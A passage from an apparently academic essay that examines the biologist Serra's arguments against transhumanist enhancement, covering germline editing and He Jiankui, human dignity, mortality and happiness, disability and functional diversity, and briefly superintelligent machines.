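- supporting open research into how well and how precisely the techniques work
- bringing together experts and citizens from around the world to advise on policy.

The journal Science published these recommendations on 19 March 2015, and Serra cited them in his speech four days later.

Following the Napa group, Serra writes that clinical germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers have settled the questions of safety and effectiveness and there is broad social agreement. The Puerto Rico letter called for safety research but did not ask anyone to hold back from building more powerful AI, so developers could continue without such agreement. Serra does not comment on this difference, though it matters for his hope of a universal consensus. He acknowledges that no global ethical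 code is in force, partly because philosophies, cultures and religions differ, and those differences will not soon disappear.

Even the stricter Napa recommendation did not prevent a breach. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to protect them against HIV. Serra had noted in Quadern de les Idees that He Jiankui acted despite the scientific community's agreement to be prudent. In 2022 Serra listed several responses, including a World Health Organization panel's proposal for a global registry of experiments that use CRISPR on humans. Serra also counted ARRIGE, an association for responsible gene editing, as a response, although it had begun work in March 2018, before the announcement.

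Serra does not mention that in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The Napa recommendations had set out what scientists should not do, but it took a national court to punish someone for doing it. Serra asks for regulation without saying who should enforce it or what the penalties should be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more specific about AI. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself.

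## Why he rejects a posthuman future even if it is possible

Serra would reject a posthuman future even if laws one day made enhancement safe and fairly distributed, because he believes that people have equal dignity whatever their abilities, and that a duty to improve those abilities would undermine that dignity. His texts from 2013 to 2022 contain five arguments for this position. The most developed concerns disability, and it is stronger against people who consider enhancement a duty than against those who only want people to be free to choose it.

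### The transhumanist case

Transhumanists begin with harms that people have long accepted because they are natural. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that some of what nature gives us is harmful, and that we are wise to refuse cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing. Humanity+ takes the same view of death in *What is Transhumanism?*. It thinks the belief that dying of old age is a fine thing comforted people when nobody could do anything about it. About 150,000 people die every day, so it estimates that delaying life extension by one week would result in a million avoidable deaths. That estimate assumes the technology would prevent every death in the world, including those from accidents and violence.

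Transhumanists also believe that adults should be free to change their own bodies and minds, which they call morphological freedom, and that parents should be free to choose how they have children. Humanity+ would let the law stop parents only in extreme cases, such as a genetic change that would clearly harm the child.

The British philosopher John Harris goes further in *Getting better all the time*, arguing that using genetic technology to make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived is "our moral duty". According to Sparrow's *Harris, harmed states and sexed bodies*, Harris reasons that an enhancement by definition makes a person's life go better. Anyone who cares about wellbeing therefore has a reason to provide it, whether it restores normal functioning or goes beyond it.

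Having a reason to do something does not make it a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger does great good, but nobody is obliged to do it. *Enhancing Evolution and Enhancing Evolution*, a reply to Harris's book, accepts that enhancement is permissible but concludes that he goes too far in calling it a duty.

### Treating the ill and enhancing the healthy

According to Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona, Serra said at the 2017 event in Barcelona that modifying the human genome could improve the lives of people who need medical treatment, but that doing it to enhance healthy people raised serious ethical doubts. In Quadern de les Idees he wrote that the new techniques should be used to fight disease, as researchers were already trying to do with some cancers and rare disorders. He reasons that illness creates a need that can justify a risky intervention, and that enhancement lacks this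 justification because healthy people have no such need.

Vaccines are the usual counterexample. They give healthy people a resistance they did not have before, so vaccination is a form of enhancement by the definition Serra used in 2022. He Jiankui's editing of healthy embryos is a similar case.

The line between treatment and enhancement is blurred, but it can still separate clear cases. Serra is also right about risk, since someone with a fatal illness can reasonably accept a dangerous treatment, while a healthy person has more to lose. But vaccines are acceptable for healthy people because they are very safe, and an equally safe and useful enhancement would be acceptable too. His argument therefore supports caution today but gives no reason to refuse enhancements once they meet that standard.

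Serra also raises a risk to later generations, quoting a 2017 paper in which Petre warns that germline editing could make the human gene pool more uniform, although people often benefit from carrying two different versions of a gene. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. But as this example shows, editing genes to prevent illness also carries this risk, so the risk does not separate treatment from enhancement.

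Humanity+ doubts that germline enhancement will ever matter much. It estimates that developing and testing the technology, and waiting for enough enhanced children to grow up, would take at least forty or fifty years. It expects adults to have more powerful ways of enhancing themselves by then. If that is right, a ban on germline editing would not affect most of the transhumanist programme.

### Dignity and human nature

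Serra holds that human beings have an inalienable dignity that belongs to human nature, including its limits. Since transhumanists want to replace that nature, he concludes that they put dignity at risk. In his 2015 speech, Serra said that people can reach happiness only if they are aware of their dignity and humble enough to accept their limitations.

This argument depends on what human nature is. In 2022 Serra used a classification by Elena Postigo, a Spanish bioethicist, which contrasts several views:

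- Naturalist views, among which Serra places transhumanism, regard a human being as matter. Nothing in the body is then off limits in itself, and people may redesign it if the result works better.
- Personalist views start from the person, who has worth in their own right. The body is part of that person, so nobody may treat it as raw material. Serra mentions these views alongside the older tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.
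- Sociocultural and existentialist views hold that culture and freedom make human nature.

Serra says that how one judges a change ethically depends on which view one adopts. He does not say which view he holds or argue that the naturalist view is wrong, though his language of dignity is closest to personalism.

The classification also fits some transhumanists badly. Sandberg told Diéguez in an interview, *Una mirada al futuro de la tecnología y del ser humano* (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2015), that transhumanists include Christians, Buddhists and existentialists. Sandberg likes to quote the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who has God tell Adam that he may shape himself into whatever form he prefers. For Pico, human dignity lies in this freedom, so someone could believe in human dignity and still want to become posthuman.

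Bostrom replies that dignity can mean either a moral status that gives someone a right to basic respect or an excellence that some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. He argues that respecting them need not reduce respect for everyone else, since Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men who owned no property without taking it from others. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman, yet reading, cities and hospitals have not taken away our dignity.

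UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which Serra quotes, supports Bostrom here. It gives everyone a right to respect "regardless of their genetic characteristics". If dignity does not depend on a person's genes, someone with edited genes has it too. Serra also quotes the declaration's description of the genome as the heritage of humanity, but omits the qualifier "in a symbolic sense".

*Commentary on Bostrom*, in The New Atlantis, criticises Bostrom's account of dignity as excellence for not addressing what dignity ultimately rests on. Without an answer, he can show in his reply only that posthumans might have dignity, not that they would.

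Diéguez calls the transhumanist future a dystopia, but he agrees with transhumanists about human nature. He told Telos that evolutionary biology gives little support to the idea of a fixed set of human properties that technology must never change. He wants neither a free market in enhancement nor a total ban. He thinks societies need agreed criteria for which changes to allow, but should be able to revise them, because nobody knows what future generations will value.

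Diéguez points out that evolution will eventually turn our species into another one, unless we die out first. This is awkward for Serra, a biologist who fears the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Sandberg compares a gradual change into posthumans to the evolution of *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens*, a small loss that brought large gains. Serra said in his speech that the power to direct our own evolution brings a great responsibility. Sandberg's comparison does not remove that responsibility, because nobody chose the earlier change.

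### Happiness and mortality

In the same speech Serra drew on the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny, who had spoken about happiness in La Vanguardia three days earlier, on the International Day of Happiness. Bilbeny said that being happy is the act of desiring, being aware of it and enjoying it, and that the aspiration to be happy compensates for being mortal. Serra asked what compensation immortal posthumans would need. He suggested that their happiness would be a mirage, like that of Dorian Gray, who in Oscar Wilde's novel stays young while his portrait ages.

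Serra's conclusion does not follow. If Bilbeny is right, immortals would have nothing to compensate for, but they could still be happy. A man might take up music to console himself for a bad leg, but people with healthy legs enjoy music too. Bilbeny's first remark counts against Serra, since an immortal could desire things and enjoy desiring them. Dorian Gray is miserable more because of his cruelty than because of his long youth.

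Serra also needs the premise that nobody can be truly happy without the prospect of death. He might defend it by arguing that an endless life would become boring. Humanity+ replies, "Why not try it and see?", and adds that people could end a life that bored them. It also suggests redesigning the brain if people always drift back to the same level of happiness. Serra's word "mirage" seems fairer here, because someone with a brain built for contentment might feel happy however badly their life was going. But this objection is to engineered happiness, so it would apply equally to a short life.

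The extra premise would also trouble the Catholic thinkers who took part in the Spanish debate, because their faith promises eternal happiness. They could answer that eternal life with God is quite different from an endless life on earth, but then the kind of life would matter rather than its length.

Diéguez sees little practical point in arguing about immortality. He prefers to discuss several extra decades of healthy life, which he considers desirable even though they might not make people happier. Serra's argument is not a reason to refuse those decades, because a person who lives to 150 is still mortal.

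A better objection would be that nobody can know whether posthuman life is good. Sandberg believes that there are valuable states that humans cannot comprehend. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, rejects building a moral case on such a promise and concludes that it leaves posthumanity an unintelligible concept "with no moral force", though he remains open to a more modest debate about enhancement. This objection weakens the case for the supposed duty in particular, since people can hardly have a duty to pursue a benefit that nobody can describe.

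### Cooperation

In his speech, Serra linked his point about cooperation and evolutionary success to happiness. He called selfishness incompatible with happiness and doubted that posthumans would be truly happy. This argument works only if enhancement makes people selfish, and he gives no evidence that it does. Evolutionary success also does not show how people ought to live. Serra himself wrote in his 2017 summary that humans had transformed their surroundings to suit themselves, often at the expense of other species.

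Sandberg cites evidence relevant to the missing premise. In a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, people were much less willing to enhance traits central to their sense of self, such as empathy, than abilities such as attention and memory. A free market in enhancements might therefore make people cleverer without making them kinder. People would be no more selfish than before, but selfish people would be better able to get their way.

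Competition between families gives Serra a better case. Humanity+ distinguishes enhancements that are good in themselves, such as better health, from "positional" ones, such as height, which help one person by putting others at a disadvantage. If all parents paid to make their children ten centimetres taller, no child would gain an advantage, and every family would bear the cost and the risk. Parents would do better to agree not to start. Humanity+ also thinks society should give less emphasis to purely positional enhancements, so the two sides are close on this point. The argument does not apply to better health, which people would value even if everyone had it.

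### Functional diversity

Serra's 2022 article makes a more careful argument, based on the experience of people with disabilities:

1. No human being is "normal". Everyone is different, and diversity is part of being human. Serra takes this from a 2006 book by Agustina Palacios and Javier Romañach.
2. Societies already treat some differences as defects. Citing the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, Serra writes that the elimination of embryos and foetuses with certain conditions increases the stigma on people who live with them. He gives people with Down syndrome and deaf people as examples.
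3. If radical enhancement became the norm, everyone without it would be in the same position. Here Serra quotes Trijsje Franssen's analysis of Harris, who regards people as harmed if they are worse off than they could have been. Unenhanced people would then count as disabled, and parents who declined to enhance their children would be guilty of harming them.
4. Society would divide people into "valid" posthumans and "invalid" subhumans. These words recall the film Gattaca, which Serra had cited in 2013.
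5. Such a division is incompatible with equal dignity, so enhancement cannot be a moral duty.

The first step resembles the "social model" of disability. *Well-Being, Pain and the Mere-Difference View of Disability* traces that model to a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, which held that society disables people by isolating and excluding them. Serra notes that some disabled people would want gene editing as a treatment and others would not, and he asks that disabled people always have a place on ethics and policy panels.

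His fear of blame is well founded, because parents can have a legal right to refuse and still be condemned for using it. Humanity+ leaves the decision to parents' consciences, but says they arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective methods, and compares this to getting medical care for a sick child. Bostrom also wants people to follow their own consciences, but he writes that, if safe alternatives existed, it would be "irresponsible" to risk having a child with diminished basic capacities.

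Other defenders of enhancement also accept that what counts as a disability can change. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, define a disability as a bodily or mental state that is likely to make a person's life go worse in given circumstances. By this definition, an ordinary memory could become a disability if most jobs came to require an enhanced one.

The best reply is that a society can value people equally while offering them improvements. Bostrom notes that peaceful societies already include people with very different abilities, and that their laws protect citizens regardless of ability. He concedes that discrimination and stigma could become serious problems, but wants social remedies for them. Serra himself cites a 2018 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, as addressing whether enhancement could be acceptable if inequalities were reduced.

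Literacy is a useful test of this reply. As reading became common, people who could not read faced disadvantages that their ancestors had not, but this was no reason to stop teaching it. Illiterate people kept their right to respect, although many suffered contempt. But many countries later made schooling compulsory. Sandberg mentions compulsory schooling when he suggests that important enhancements may come to seem so essential that taxpayers fund them for everyone. An optional improvement can thus become compulsory, which is what Serra fears.

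More seriously, his argument conflicts with his distinction between treatment and enhancement. That distinction depends on an idea of normal health, but the functional diversity argument denies that anyone is normal. *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* describes two options for someone who gives normality no moral weight. One is to treat the lack of an enhancement as a harm. There would then be as much reason to raise someone's IQ from 100 to 130 as from 70 to 100, if wellbeing rose equally. The other is to regard even blindness and severe cognitive impairment as mere differences.

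Neither option suits Serra, who wants medicine to fight disease but does not want to describe ordinary people as harmed. He could define illness by the pain or early death it causes, which would separate cancer from deafness. But ageing also causes pain and death, so he would then be close to the transhumanist view that ageing is a disease.

### Superintelligent machines

Humanity+ counts wholly artificial intelligences among the possible posthumans, but most of Serra's arguments concern only altered people. Building a superintelligent machine neither treats nor enhances a patient, and it doesn't change human nature. The happiness argument is about what people would lose by becoming immortal.

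Serra does not discuss whether machines could have dignity. Bostrom would extend moral recognition and legal rights to all who need them, whether "flesh or silicon". If dignity belongs only to human nature, a machine could never have it, however intelligent it became.

His point about cooperation applies better to machines than to enhanced people. Humans evolved to live in groups, and their enhanced descendants might keep the tendency to cooperate. Machines did not evolve this way, so nobody can assume that they will cooperate as people do.

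Serra does not apply his functional diversity argument to machines, but it also carries over to them. If machines surpassed people at most kinds of work, a society that ranked everyone by performance would place all humans below machines. Serra's principle that people have equal dignity however "(im)perfect" they are would then protect everyone, as it now protects people with disabilities. And if people could keep up only by merging with machines, as Kurzweil proposes, those who refused an implant might face the same blame as parents who refused to enhance their children.
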